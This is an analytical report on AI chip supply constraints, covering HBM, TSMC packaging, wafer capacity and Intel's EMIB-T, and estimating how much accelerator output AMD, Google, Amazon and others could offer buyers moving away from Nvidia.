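The MI455X has 15% more computing power per package but 23% less per gigabyte of memory. If HBM is the scarcest part, moving it from Nvidia to AMD reduces the world's total peak computing power, even if every stack reaches a working chip. Customers who need memory to hold very large models would lose less, since the total memory stays the same. The computing power figures are the manufacturers' theoretical maximums, and real performance depends heavily on software.

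Other pairs of chips give different results. Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X both have 288 gigabytes of the older HBM3E, so the memory for a million B300s could in principle supply a million MI355Xs. But their packaging differs, because the B300 uses CoWoS-L and the MI355X uses CoWoS-S. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra, to carry about four times as much memory as Rubin, so the memory for one Rubin Ultra would supply between two and three MI455Xs.

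Speed is unlikely to stop AMD from using Nvidia's HBM4. The MI455X runs each memory connection at about 7.6 gigabits a second, according to Chips and Cheese's *AMD's Instinct MI455X*. Nvidia originally wanted about 11 but seems to have settled for less. At CES in January 2026, it promised 22 terabytes a second of bandwidth for Rubin, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported. Nvidia now lists 19.2 terabytes a second, which implies about 9.4 gigabits a second per connection, still well above what AMD needs.

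AMD could therefore use memory that is too slow for Nvidia. This helps AMD in a shortage, but it also means AMD may already be buying stacks that Nvidia would have rejected, and a cut in Nvidia's orders would not free up those stacks. Custom base dies and AMD's own approval tests could still hinder AMD's use of such memory.

### Whether packaging and memory are still the tightest inputs

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers used about 12% of the world's advanced logic dies in 2025. Chiam and colleagues expected AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Their figures are higher partly because AI's use of advanced wafers grew quickly and partly because the two sources measure different things.

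Epoch AI counts only accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, and compares them with all wafers made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes. Chiam and colleagues count accelerators, the processors used alongside them and networking chips, and compare them with 3-nanometre wafers alone. In 2025, most AI chips used the 5-nanometre family, which includes Nvidia's 4-nanometre-class processes.

AI accelerators' share of wafer supply depends heavily on which wafers are counted. Epoch AI's more detailed model estimates that they used about 10% of the world's roughly 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025, or about 380,000. If all of those had been 3-nanometre, they would have made up about 27% of the 1.4 million 3-nanometre wafers supplied that year. The increase from 27% to 86% reflects more AI chips and a wider definition of AI demand, partly offset by TSMC's growing capacity.

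In 2025, a rival could have found wafers by taking a small part of the capacity that phone and PC makers used. If AI takes 86% of 3-nanometre output in 2027, those customers will have only 14% left, so most of the wafers a rival could take over would have to come from other AI companies. Nvidia is the largest of these, so its cancelled orders would be more valuable to rivals than in 2025.

TSMC is adding capacity, but little of it will arrive in the next few months. C.C. Wei said in July that the shortage of advanced capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined, according to TechNews' *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景* (2026). TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3-nanometre production. On its October earnings call, it said that its second Arizona factory would start production in the third quarter of 2027 and another 3-nanometre factory, in Tainan, in the first half of 2028.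 According to 周, it also expects to double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027. This should help AMD, although phone makers are also moving to 2-nanometre chips.

Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as "tight but easing" in March because TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for dies it couldn't make. Later reports are less optimistic about CoWoS-L, the version that Nvidia and AMD both need. TrendForce reported that it remained tight and that ASE might take on some of the work of attaching dies to interposers. In October, Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20% and advanced wafer prices by 5% to 10%. Customers who wanted more wafers than their original allocation, as a rival trying to replace Nvidia's chips would, might pay up to 25% more.

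Substrates may also limit output. An insulating film separates the layers of wiring in each substrate, and one Japanese company, Ajinomoto, makes most of the world's supply. Larger packages need larger substrates and more film. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC's 9.5-reticle package, due in 2027, would need a substrate of 120 by 150 millimetres. Nvidia's advance payment to Ibiden and its reservations at Unimicron and Kinsus suggest that it expects substrates to remain scarce, but they don't show how many accelerators the shortage is delaying. If Nvidia ordered fewer substrates, AMD could use the film and factory time this freed, provided Nvidia's contracts allowed it.

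A cancelled Nvidia order could quickly relieve the shortage of testing capacity. If Rubin takes seven times as long to test as Hopper, each cancelled Rubin would free as much machine time as seven Hoppers need, and the machines could test other chips instead. A rival that needed new machines would wait much longer. Tom's Hardware reports that delivery times for chipmaking equipment, once three to six months, are now as long as eight.

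Memory will probably still be the hardest of these inputs to get in 2027, because its makers have already sold nearly all their HBM for that year. The next limit is likely to be 2-nanometre dies or SoIC bonding for AMD, and 3-nanometre wafers or the right version of CoWoS for Google and Amazon.

### How much rivals could use after three, six and twelve months

No analyst appears to have published an estimate of how much of Nvidia's packaging capacity rivals could convert to their own chips, so the ranges below are this report's own estimates, based on the lags and mismatches described above. They show the share of Nvidia's freed monthly packaging capacity, measured in wafers, that would be reaching customers as rival chips. They assume that Nvidia also gives up wafer starts and memory, and that rivals get no warning.

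The last column applies these shares to the earlier example, in which Nvidia loses 30% of its demand and its rivals gain 14% more packaging if they can use all the capacity Nvidia frees.

| Time after the release | Share of released packaging that rivals can use | Resulting growth in rivals' packaging |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0–10% | 0–1% |
| 6 months | 15–40% | 2–6% |
| 12 months | 40–75% | 6–11% |

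A chip that ships after three months has to enter packaging by about the end of the first month. Rivals could use only dies and memory they already had, and few companies have large stocks of either in a shortage.

After six months, the first chips from new wafers would just be appearing. The upper figure of 40% requires TSMC to reassign Nvidia's wafer starts to rivals within days and memory makers to redirect their HBM almost as quickly. The lower figure is more likely if Nvidia and its suppliers spend two or three months renegotiating contracts.

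After a year, rivals would have had time to make new dies, and equipment ordered at the start should have arrived, though TSMC might still be installing it. AMD could still be short of 2-nanometre dies, and TSMC might not have converted enough CoWoS-L lines for chips that need CoWoS-S. The upper figure is below 100% because the parts Nvidia gives up would rarely come in exactly the proportions a rival needs.

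Advance notice would improve all three figures. If Nvidia's customers cancelled orders six months before delivery, and Nvidia told TSMC at once, rivals could start their wafers while Nvidia was still using the packaging lines. They might then be able to fill 15% to 40% of the freed slots immediately.

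## How many chips could AMD, Google, Amazon and custom designers offer new buyers?

Rivals would need six months to a year to turn much of the capacity Nvidia released into chips. Until then, a buyer who wants to leave Nvidia depends on what the rivals already plan to make, and most of that output is already meant for particular customers or for the designers' own use. AMD knows which data centres its 2027 GPUs will go to. Amazon doesn't plan to offer its Trainium chips outside its own cloud until late 2027, and Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI design chips mainly for themselves. Google is the most open about seeking new customers, but it doesn't publish how many TPUs it has left to sell.

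### AMD

AMD began shipping the MI455X in volume in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kovar's *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (2026). AMD's data centre revenue was $8.5 billion that quarter, and the company expects about 50% more in the fourth, according to Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026). That would be roughly $12.8 billion. These figures include server processors, so they don't show how many accelerators AMD ships.

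AMD's packaging supply gives one estimate of how many accelerators it could make. In Digital Citizen's split of AMD's CoWoS wafers, the Venice server processor takes 50,000 of 130,000 wafers in 2026 and 270,000 of 530,000 in 2027. That leaves 80,000 wafers in 2026 and 260,000 in 2027, mostly for accelerators. If nine packages of the MI455X's probable size fit on a wafer and 97% of them work, the 2027 wafers would produce about 2.3 million accelerators. The 2026 wafers would produce between 0.7 million and 1.2 million, depending on how many were smaller, older models.

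AMD's 2027 supply can also be estimated from electricity use. On AMD's earnings call in November 2026, an analyst referred to roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD deployments planned for 2027. A Helios rack of 72 GPUs can draw at least 240 kilowatts, so 3 gigawatts would power at most 12,500 racks, or 900,000 GPUs. If a fifth of the power went to cooling and other equipment, the rest would power at most 720,000 GPUs.

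The packaging estimate is about three times the electricity estimate. It could be too high because analysts' wafer figures describe what AMD wants, and TSMC may not supply all of it. AMD may also lack the memory or 2-nanometre dies to fill every package, and chips that enter packaging in November 2027 will not ship until 2028. The electricity estimate could be too low because the 3 gigawatts may leave out smaller customers and older chips. For 2027, the electricity estimate still seems the better guide because it refers to planned deployments. The 3-gigawatt figure came from an analyst, not AMD, but Lisa Su did not dispute it in the answer Kovar reports.

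Large customers have already claimed much of this output. AMD announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of its GPUs over several years, and in February 2026 it announced an agreement of the same size with Meta. If AMD supplies 3 gigawatts a year, those two agreements alone equal four years of its output. Both run over several generations of chips, so they will not take all of AMD's 2027 output, but Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle are also installing Helios racks.

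The analyst had asked whether customers would have the money and land for their 2027 deployments. Su replied that AMD had planned the increase with them and that "we know where the GPUs are going". Nearly all the GPUs for the planned deployments therefore probably have a destination already.

AMD could still redirect racks meant for one customer to another, for example if OpenAI's building is six months late and OpenAI can't use them yet. Delays at the largest customers may be a new buyer's best chance of getting a large number of AMD chips in 2027. Smaller orders could go through HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, which were due to start shipping Helios systems in the last quarter of 2026. These companies make it easier for a small firm to place an order, but they can ship only as many GPUs as AMD allocates to them.

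### Google

Google's current TPUs are the 8t, for training models, and the 8i, for running them. Google rents them out in its cloud. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, said on an October 2026 call that the company now also installs TPU systems in customers' own data centres and supplies other cloud providers (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI have signed agreements.

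A neocloud can therefore own TPUs instead of reselling Google's cloud, but it would still depend on a competitor for its hardware. It would also have to buy the whole system, since Google combines the chips with its own software and optical networking.

Kurian said that Google had over 100 significant TPU customers and that TPU sales had contributed meaningfully to revenue growth, but he gave no chip count. The packaging estimates allow only a rough guess. DIGITIMES expects Broadcom and MediaTek, Google's design partners, to need 393,000 CoWoS wafers in 2027, enough for 3.4 million to 6.1 million accelerators at nine to 16 packages per wafer. The range includes chips that Broadcom makes for other companies and excludes any TPUs that Intel packages.

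Anthropic, which has the best-known claim on these chips, announced in October 2025 that it would use up to a million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026. A million chips would be 16% to 29% of the 2027 range, but Google will not deliver them all in one year, and Anthropic's needs have probably grown since the announcement.

Google's own needs are harder to subtract. Its Gemini app has a billion users, and developers were running more than four times as much text through its models as a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). Outsiders can't calculate how many TPUs are left for new buyers without knowing how many Google keeps for this work.

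IBTimes UK also reported that higher inventory to support TPU sales had reduced the cash flow of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which is one sign that Google has chips to deliver. For its 2025 estimates, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* treated Google as holding no finished chips, because Google's manufacturing partners held them. Alphabet now seems to be building up stock for outside customers, but this stock may already be committed to signed orders, and some of it may be parts.

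### Did Google cut its production target for lack of CoWoS?

Google reportedly lowered a TPU production target because it couldn't get enough CoWoS. The reports are plausible, but Google's public statements don't settle whether they are true. TSMC's chief executive has said that packaging limits his customers' growth. KGI expected a shortage of CoWoS-S to hold back MediaTek in 2027.

This evidence shows that Google could have run short of packaging, but not that it changed its plans, or that packaging was the reason if it did. HBM and TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers were scarce too, and a shortage of either would also have reduced the number of TPUs.

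A lower target for one model might not mean fewer TPUs overall. *Google outlines AI compute expansion, speeds TPU cycle to 6 months* (Lin, 2026) reports that Google has shortened the cycle between TPU generations to six months, so Google might make fewer of one generation to make more of the next. And a company that cut its target from, for example, twice last year's output to one and a half times would still be planning to grow by 50%.

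The reports also seem to conflict with Google's sales effort, since a company that can't make enough chips presumably has little reason to look for more customers. In July 2026, Google was reportedly courting neoclouds that had built their businesses around Nvidia (Chen, 2026, *Google reportedly ramps up TPU push to court Nvidia-backed cloud providers*).

Google's shortage of data centres may be worse than its shortage of chips. It sells TPUs to others but also rents computing capacity from other cloud companies, and Alphabet's finance chief expected the rentals to reduce profit margins in the near term, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). If Google has TPUs but no powered building ready for them, a neocloud with an empty one is a useful partner. Google may also be taking orders now for chips it expects to make in late 2027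 or 2028, when it should have more packaging.

Either explanation is consistent with a CoWoS shortage in 2026, so the sales effort neither disproves the reports nor shows that Google has many TPUs to spare. If Google or Anthropic rented a neocloud's TPUs as soon as they were running, the neocloud would have replaced its Nvidia chips, but its other customers would have no new chips to rent.

### Fubon's forecast for 2028

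Google's output could be much larger by 2028. Jacobs reports in *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028* that the broker Fubon forecasts 12 million to 15 million ninth-generation TPUs, compared with 12.4 million Nvidia data centre GPUs. Fubon's 2026 estimate for Nvidia, 8.2 million GPUs, looks reasonable because it comes to about ten GPUs for each CoWoS wafer Nvidia reportedly booked, which is close to the industry average.

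The TPU forecast is less certain because it would require Google to make two to four times as many chips as the packaging estimates suggest for 2027. Fubon's analysts doubt that TSMC alone could meet Google's demand and think Intel could help. Jacobs also describes the TPUs as deployed "by 2028", which could mean a total over more than one year, while the Nvidia figure appears to be for a single year.

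Even if the forecast is right, equal numbers of chips wouldn't mean equal computing power. By SemiAnalysis' figures, a Rubin GPU uses slightly more 3-nanometre wafer capacity than two seventh-generation TPUs. At that ratio, 12 million to 15 million TPUs would contain about as much processor silicon as 5.6 million to 7 million Rubins. Ninth-generation TPUs will probably be larger, with four compute dies each, so the ratio could be quite different by 2028. No performance comparison with Nvidia's Rubin or Rubin Ultra is available yet.

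The forecast also covers all of Google's production. If Google used 80% of 12 million TPUs for itself and Anthropic, outside buyers would share 2.4 million. If it used 95%, they would share 600,000.

### Amazon

On Amazon's October 2026 earnings call, chief executive Andy Jassy said that its cloud business, AWS, was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). That is about 6,200 a day, or 2.25 million a year. Jassy didn't say how many were Trainium chips, and AWS also installs Nvidia GPUs, so at that pace Amazon could be installing at most 2.25 million Trainium chips a year.

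Anthropic uses a large share of Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon said in October 2025 that Anthropic would be using more than a million Trainium2 chips by the end of that year. Later agreements probably add to this. Customers' spending commitments for Trainium and for Graviton, Amazon's server processor, have grown more than twentyfold in a year, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). AWS has $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, but that total covers all its services, including storage and databases, so it doesn't show how many Trainium chips are still free. Amazon (2026) also listed new AWS agreements with Meta and OpenAI in its results, but didn't say which chips they would use.

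Jassy said Amazon was saving "a fair bit of capacity", presumably for smaller customers, though he could also see large capacity deals stretching into 2029. He didn't say how much Amazon was saving, and some of it may be Nvidia GPUs. On the same call, he said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as AWS installed it. A company that needs a few hundred Trainium chips can probably rent them, while one that needs 50,000 would have to negotiate and wait.

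Buyers will have to wait longer to own Trainium chips. Jassy said Amazon intends to offer them outside AWS at the end of 2027 because customers keep asking for them. A foreign neocloud could wait for Trainium to avoid Nvidia's location checks, but by then the Chip Security Act might require similar checks on Trainium.

### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft's current accelerator is the Maia 200. Meta develops its MTIA chips with Broadcom. OpenAI and Broadcom announced in October 2025 that they would deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI's own accelerators between late 2026 and the end of 2029. Kovar reported that OpenAI has chosen AMD's Turin server processors to run alongside its first custom accelerators, so it seems close to installing them.

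Estimates of Microsoft's and Meta's chip output in 2026 and 2027 are mostly guesswork. Epoch AI doesn't track their chips, but the roughly 13% of CoWoS capacity that it left unattributed in 2025, about 84,000 wafers, is a rough ceiling on what the two companies could have used together that year.

A buyer leaving Nvidia is unlikely to be able to buy any of these chips. It might unknowingly use a Maia chip when it runs software on Microsoft's cloud, but Microsoft designs the chip largely to reduce the cost of its own services.

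These companies could still help indirectly. Microsoft and Meta also buy from AMD, and if one of them met more of its needs with its own chips, it might take fewer MI455Xs, leaving AMD more to sell to a neocloud. The total number of accelerators would not rise if they all needed the same packaging and memory, because each additional Maia chip would use supplies that AMD also needs.

### Is a lack of supply really what limits the rivals?

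AMD, Google and Amazon all describe demand as exceptionally strong, but they have an incentive to tell shareholders this. AMD CEO Lisa Su had earlier acknowledged that demand exceeded what AMD could supply. When an analyst asked in November whether AMD could sell more if it had more components, she was less direct, saying that demand was strong and that AMD was working with its suppliers to increase output.

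The companies' spending is better evidence. Amazon expects to invest about $220 billion in 2026 and "meaningfully more" in 2027, mostly in AWS. Google pays other companies for computing capacity even though this reduces its profits. Neither decision would make much sense if the companies had large numbers of idle accelerators in working data centres.

If AMD had far more orders than chips, it could charge new customers more, which would tend to raise its gross margin. Yet AMD expects a gross margin of 55% in the fourth quarter of 2026, far below the 72% to 73% that Nvidia expects for its next fiscal year. Other factors could explain some of this gap. AMD's figure also covers its PC and gaming chips, a new product like Helios is expensive to make at first, and large customers may have negotiated their prices before the shortage became so severe.

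The terms of AMD's largest agreements support that last explanation. AMD gave OpenAI and Meta the right to buy its shares for very little as they install its GPUs. It would hardly have offered this if it already had a long queue of equally good customers. AMD still had to compete for large orders in late 2025 and early 2026, but by November 2026 its main difficulty was making enough chips to fill them.

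AMD's supply isn't fixed either. In November Su said she expected AMD's data-centre AI revenue to grow faster in 2027 than she had projected in August, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMD Stock Surges After Hours As Q3 Sales Surge 45%* (2026). If AMD had already committed every chip it could make, extra demand could have raised that forecast only through higher prices. More likely, AMD obtained more components, or the August forecast was cautious. A buyer who approaches AMD now may therefore get some chips that were not in the August plan, though larger customers will be asking for them too.

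Electricity and buildings also limit how many chips Nvidia's rivals can supply. AMD cannot deliver finished racks to a customer whose data centre isn't ready. A buyer leaving Nvidia has an advantage if it has a powered site and cash, because it can take racks that another customer has to postpone.

### What remains after existing promises

| Supplier | Possible output in 2027 | How an outside buyer gets the chips | Evidence of uncommitted supply |
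|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | 0.7–0.9 million from planned deployments, or up to 2.3 million from packaging estimates | Purchase from AMD or a server maker | Little, unless large customers are late |
| Google | 3.4–6.1 million, including other Broadcom customers | Rental or purchase of a complete system | Higher inventory and a search for new customers, but no quantity |
| Amazon | No reliable estimate | Rental, with purchase possible from late 2027 | "A fair bit" of cloud capacity of unknown type |
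| Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI | No reliable estimate | Microsoft's cloud services at most | None |

Only AMD's figures allow even a rough calculation of how many chips would be left for new buyers. If delays at large customers freed 5% of the 720,000 to 900,000 GPUs AMD may deploy in 2027, 36,000 to 45,000 GPUs would become available, or 500 to 625 Helios racks.

Suppose that buyers of a tenth of Nvidia's chips wanted to leave. By Fubon's estimate for 2026, they would need to replace about 820,000 GPUs a year, which is roughly all of AMD's planned deployments for 2027. The 5% of those deployments that came free would replace about one in twenty of the GPUs. AMD's MI455X is more powerful than most of the Nvidia chips sold in 2026, so the buyers would need somewhat fewer chips, but still far more than that 5% would supply.

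If AMD's output were closer to 2.3 million GPUs, it would have more than a million beyond those needed for the 3 gigawatts, and buyers leaving Nvidia might get many of them. To make that many, AMD would need TSMC to meet its full demand for packaging, and would have to find enough HBM in a year when the supply is nearly sold out.

Google is the larger unknown. One per cent of its possible 2027 output would be 34,000 to 61,000 TPUs, as many chips as AMD might have left in the example. If Google reserved a tenth of its TPUs for neoclouds, it could help them more in 2027 than any other supplier. Whether it does so depends on how much computing power it wants for itself, which only Google knows.

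### Who could leave first

Google and Amazon can leave Nvidia most easily because they decide how to use the chips they design. Google can move its own work to TPUs and keep its Nvidia GPUs for cloud customers who ask for them, without having to find a seller or outbid anyone for finished TPUs. Jassy also argues that running on its own chips gives Amazon a cost advantage, so both companies have reasons to switch that are unrelated to governance.

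Each TPU that Google uses itself is unavailable to outside customers. If large cloud companies responded to governed chips by moving more of their own work off Nvidia, they would leave fewer alternatives for other buyers. They would also buy fewer Nvidia GPUs, so more governed chips would be available to the firms that had wanted alternatives.

Anthropic, a large AI developer, already uses chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, and has adapted its software to several kinds of chip. It could run new work on any of these three companies' chips, up to the amount in its contracts. For more than that, it would have to wait like other customers, but its size and long-term plans make it attractive to suppliers.

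A small cloud firm has none of these advantages. It has to buy on the open market, usually through a server maker, and its customers may insist on Nvidia because they wrote their software for CUDA. It may also have to persuade a lender that it can rent out unfamiliar chips. Many of the foreign neoclouds that must use Fleet Intelligence are in this position. They have the most reason to leave Nvidia but would often find it hardest.

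Small buyers do have one advantage, which is that AMD can fit in a small order more easily. If a European neocloud wanted 10,000 MI455Xs in place of its next Nvidia order, it would need about 139 Helios racks, or 1.1% to 1.4% of the racks AMD may deploy in 2027. AMD could probably find that many if a larger customer fell behind schedule, particularly for a firm that had power and could pay in advance. But if 50 neoclouds each wanted 10,000 GPUs, the total would be 500,000, and AMD could supply them only by breaking its promises to OpenAI, Meta or its other large customers.

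## Can rivals avoid TSMC packaging or high-bandwidth memory?

AMD could serve more of those neoclouds if it found packaging outside TSMC, or if the buyers accepted accelerators without HBM. Intel expects to package other companies' accelerators in volume in 2027, and its capacity may be large enough to matter in 2028, but those chips will still need HBM. Some companies already sell chips without HBM, though most of these are better for running models than for training them.

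### How Intel's EMIB-T differs from CoWoS-L

Intel's EMIB-T and TSMC's CoWoS-L both use small silicon bridges to connect neighbouring dies. In CoWoS-L, TSMC embeds the bridges in an interposer, attaches the dies to it and then mounts the module on a substrate. EMIB (Embedded Multi-die Interconnect Bridge) has no interposer. Intel sets the bridges into cavities in the substrate and attaches the dies directly to it, which saves an assembly step.

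Intel has made standard EMIB in volume since 2017, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year*. It worked for server processors but not for accelerators with HBM4, because its bridges had no vertical channels. Power had to take a longer path around them through the substrate, and the added resistance limited the current that reached the dies. EMIB-T adds through-silicon vias to the bridges, so power can go straight up through them. Nvidia's Rubin needs memory that runs at about 9.4 gigabits a second per connection. According to Lori Scott of Intel's foundry business, its engineers have shown that EMIB-T can run the coming HBM4E memory at over 12 gigabits a second.

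EMIB-T may also be cheaper than CoWoS. Bernstein analysts estimate that EMIB packaging costs in the low hundreds of dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on a Rubin-class accelerator. But at the illustrative $15 per gigabyte used earlier, the memory in one Rubin costs over $4,300, so a rival would probably care less about this saving than about getting more packaging.

### Why a design cannot simply move to Intel

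AMD couldn't use Intel's EMIB-T to package parts it had ordered for CoWoS-L. The solder bumps under each die have to line up with the bridges and power connections below, and AMD settles the bump pattern before TSMC starts the wafers. Moving to EMIB-T would require a new substrate and probably changes to the dies. The new package would also bend differently when heated and deliver power by a different route, so AMD would have to repeat much of its testing, including its approval of the memory.

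A redesign is feasible, however. Intel advertises that EMIB-T makes it easier to reuse circuit designs from other kinds of packaging. In March 2025 Mark Gardner, who runs Intel's packaging and test business, said the company was already using standard EMIB or Foveros, its die-stacking method, to produce chips that customers had first designed for CoWoS. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, has worked with Intel on EMIB-T design (Bhattacharya, *Accelerating Next-Generation EMIB-T Packaging*, 2026).

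Even if a rival redesigned its chip for Intel's EMIB-T packaging, TSMC would normally still make the logic dies. Industry sources in 聯合新聞網's *英特爾 EMIB-T 量產推進 業界看有利台積電先進製程放量* expect TSMC to keep making the most advanced wafers whoever does the packaging. EMIB-T therefore doesn't help a rival that lacks 2-nanometre or 3-nanometre dies. The exceptions are chips whose dies Intel also makes, such as its planned Jaguar Shores accelerator and, according to Tom's Hardware, a version of Microsoft's Maia.

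### Google's reported order for 2028

In June 2026 The Information reported that Google had ordered more than 3 million TPUs from Intel for production in 2028, after months of testing Intel's packaging. Neither company confirmed the order, and Reuters could not verify it, according to NewsGhana's *Reported Google Chip Order Sends Intel Shares Surging*. James (2026), in *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs*, described it as a packaging order. That is more likely than Intel making the whole chip, as some coverage implied, because TSMC makes all of Google's current TPUs.

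The order was still unconfirmed in December 2026. Intel then named Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft as its announced EMIB customers and said others had not gone public, according to 聯合新聞網's *砸27億美元擴產！英特爾三大HBM廠完成認證 挑戰台積先進封裝霸主地位*.

Other evidence makes the order plausible. SemiAnalysis wrote that Google's next TPU, code-named Humufish, would use EMIB-T instead of CoWoS, according to 聯合新聞網's *Google新一代TPU傳不用CoWoS 台積封裝訂單遭英特爾狙擊*. TrendForce also expects Google to adopt EMIB-T in 2027. In December 2025, TrendForce said a CoWoS shortage had made Google cut its 2026 target by a million TPUs. If so, Google had a strong motive to find an alternative.

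Morgan Stanley expects Google to deploy at least 6 million TPUs across 2027 and 2028, so three million would be at most half of that total. If Fubon's much higher forecast for 2028 is right, three million would be 20% to 25% of that year's output.

### How much could Intel package?

EMIB-T doesn't use interposer wafers, so analysts convert Intel's capacity into the number of CoWoS wafers that would carry the same packages. TecnoAndroid cites Taiwanese estimates of 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month for Intel in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. It also reports that TSMC's capacity could reach 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028.

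Intel's output in 2027 would be at most 180,000 to 240,000 wafers, or 8% to 11% of the demand that DIGITIMES expects at TSMC. The actual share may be about half that, because Intel is just beginning production and may not reach the estimated rate until the end of the year.

In 2028 Intel could package the equivalent of 480,000 to 540,000 wafers if it kept up the estimated rate all year. At nine to 16 packages per wafer, 3 million TPUs would need about 190,000 to 330,000 wafers, or a third to two-thirds of the total. That would leave 150,000 to 350,000 for Amazon, Microsoft and other customers.

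Larger packages would use much more of Intel's capacity. The first EMIB-T product Intel has put into production for a customer measures nine reticles, and only about five square interposers of that size would fit on a wafer. If Google's TPU were as large, 3 million of them would need 600,000 wafers, more than Intel's entire estimated capacity. Either the TPU is smaller, Intel will have more capacity than analysts expect, or Intel will deliver part of the order after 2028.

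Intel plans to spend $2.7 billion in 2027 and 2028 on equipment for a new packaging plant in Penang, Malaysia. The plant will also package Intel's own server processors, many of which use EMIB and are in short supply.

Scarce substrates are a further limit. Dave Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, said in October 2026 that the company was short of both substrates and wafers. Intel expects about 40% more substrate capacity, but not until the second half of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shifts production capacity from consumer to server CPUs*. EMIB-T makes substrates harder to manufacture because the bridges sit inside them. A rival that moved from CoWoS to EMIB-T would need no interposer but would depend even more on substrates.

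### What Intel has disclosed about yield

Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in July 2026 that EMIB-T was meeting its yield and reliability targets. In December, Lee Seok-hee, who runs advanced packaging at Intel's foundry business, said that mature EMIB substrates had reached yields well above 80%. According to 聯合新聞網's *英特爾祭出先進封裝版摩爾定律 從9倍光罩挑戰40倍*, he added that the nine-reticle version was ahead of its year-end target but gave no figure.

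Intel's 80% yield is not comparable to the 98% that TSMC reports for its large CoWoS packages, because Intel's figure covers substrates alone. If Intel finds a bad substrate before attaching anything to it, it loses only the substrate. At an 80% yield, it would have to start 125 substrates to get 100 good ones.

The yield of finished packages matters far more, because each failure at that stage destroys logic dies and HBM. Intel hasn't published this yield. At 90%, Google would need parts for 3.33 million TPUs to get 3 million working ones, compared with 3.06 million at 98%. At eight memory stacks per TPU, the difference would be about 2.2 million stacks, enough for 180,000 of AMD's MI455Xs.

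### Would TSMC take Intel's customers back?

On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked whether the company would support customers that had chosen EMIB-T and then ran short of supply. C.C. Wei said he was trying not to answer directly, but then said "yes, we will be", Asianet Newsable reported. He said his first priority was for customers' products to reach the market smoothly. TSMC has a commercial reason to help, since it can't sell Google more logic wafers if Google has nowhere to package the dies.

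聯合新聞網 noted that Google's TPU could return to TSMC if Intel fell behind schedule. Google would then need a version of the package designed for CoWoS, and the switch could take many months unless it had already prepared one.

TSMC would also need enough capacity. If its packaging lines grow steadily to 260,000 wafers a month by the end of 2028, they could handle about 2.7 million wafers that year. Packaging 3 million TPUs would take 7% to 12% of them. Some of those wafers might otherwise have gone to AMD or Amazon, so a failure at Intel could leave less packaging for rivals that had never planned to use EMIB-T.

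### Nvidia could use Intel too

Nvidia invested $5 billion in Intel in September 2025. In January 2026, DIGITIMES reported that Intel might handle up to 25% of the packaging for Nvidia's Feynman GPUs, due in 2028. Nvidia has been evaluating Intel's packaging for these GPUs but had reportedly placed no order by June 2026, according to HotHardware's *Intel Foundry Challenges TSMC Dominance With Massive Google AI Chip Order*.

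Nvidia may need more than a million CoWoS wafers in 2027. If Feynman eventually needed a million a year and Intel packaged a quarter of them, Nvidia would use 250,000 wafers, or about half of Intel's estimated capacity for 2028. Adding Google's reported order could use up nearly all of that capacity. Feynman will make up only part of Nvidia's sales in its first year, so the conflict over Intel's capacity would probably come in 2029.

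Nvidia and Intel's customers may also rely on the same supplier, Amkor. Intel has outsourced some EMIB assembly to Amkor's plant in Songdo, South Korea, and plans to use Amkor sites in Portugal and Arizona. Nvidia has prepaid for Amkor capacity in South Korea and Arizona. The two companies may use different production lines, but they will need some of the same engineers, buildings and testing equipment.

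### Packaging at ASE, SPIL and Amkor

AMD introduced its own bridge technology, the Elevated Fanout Bridge, with the MI250X accelerator in 2021. The bridges sit in a moulded layer above the substrate and connect the processor to its HBM. Unlike EMIB, this design needs no cavities in the substrate, so AMD can use a more ordinary one. SPIL, a Taiwanese packaging company owned by ASE, has a similar process called fan-out embedded bridge.

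AMD has already sold an HBM accelerator, the MI250X, that used bridges without TSMC's CoWoS-L. But the MI250X had eight stacks of older memory, while the MI455X has 12 stacks of HBM4, with twice as many data connections per stack. AMD designed the MI455X for CoWoS-L, so moving it to an outside packaging company (OSAT) would mean another redesign. A chip due in 2028 or later is a better candidate, since AMD could plan for an OSAT's bridge packaging from the start.

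AMD's Venice processor and Nvidia's dedicated lines at SPIL will also take up much of the OSATs' new capacity. Venice needs no HBM, which makes it easier for a new supplier to package.

### Samsung's combined offer

Samsung is the only company that makes HBM, produces advanced logic dies and can package the two together. In July 2024 it announced an order from Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company, for chips made on its 2-nanometre process and packaged with I-Cube, its equivalent of CoWoS. This could help a rival that can't get enough capacity at TSMC. Samsung might even reserve HBM for a customer to win that customer's logic orders, though it hasn't announced any commitment to do so.

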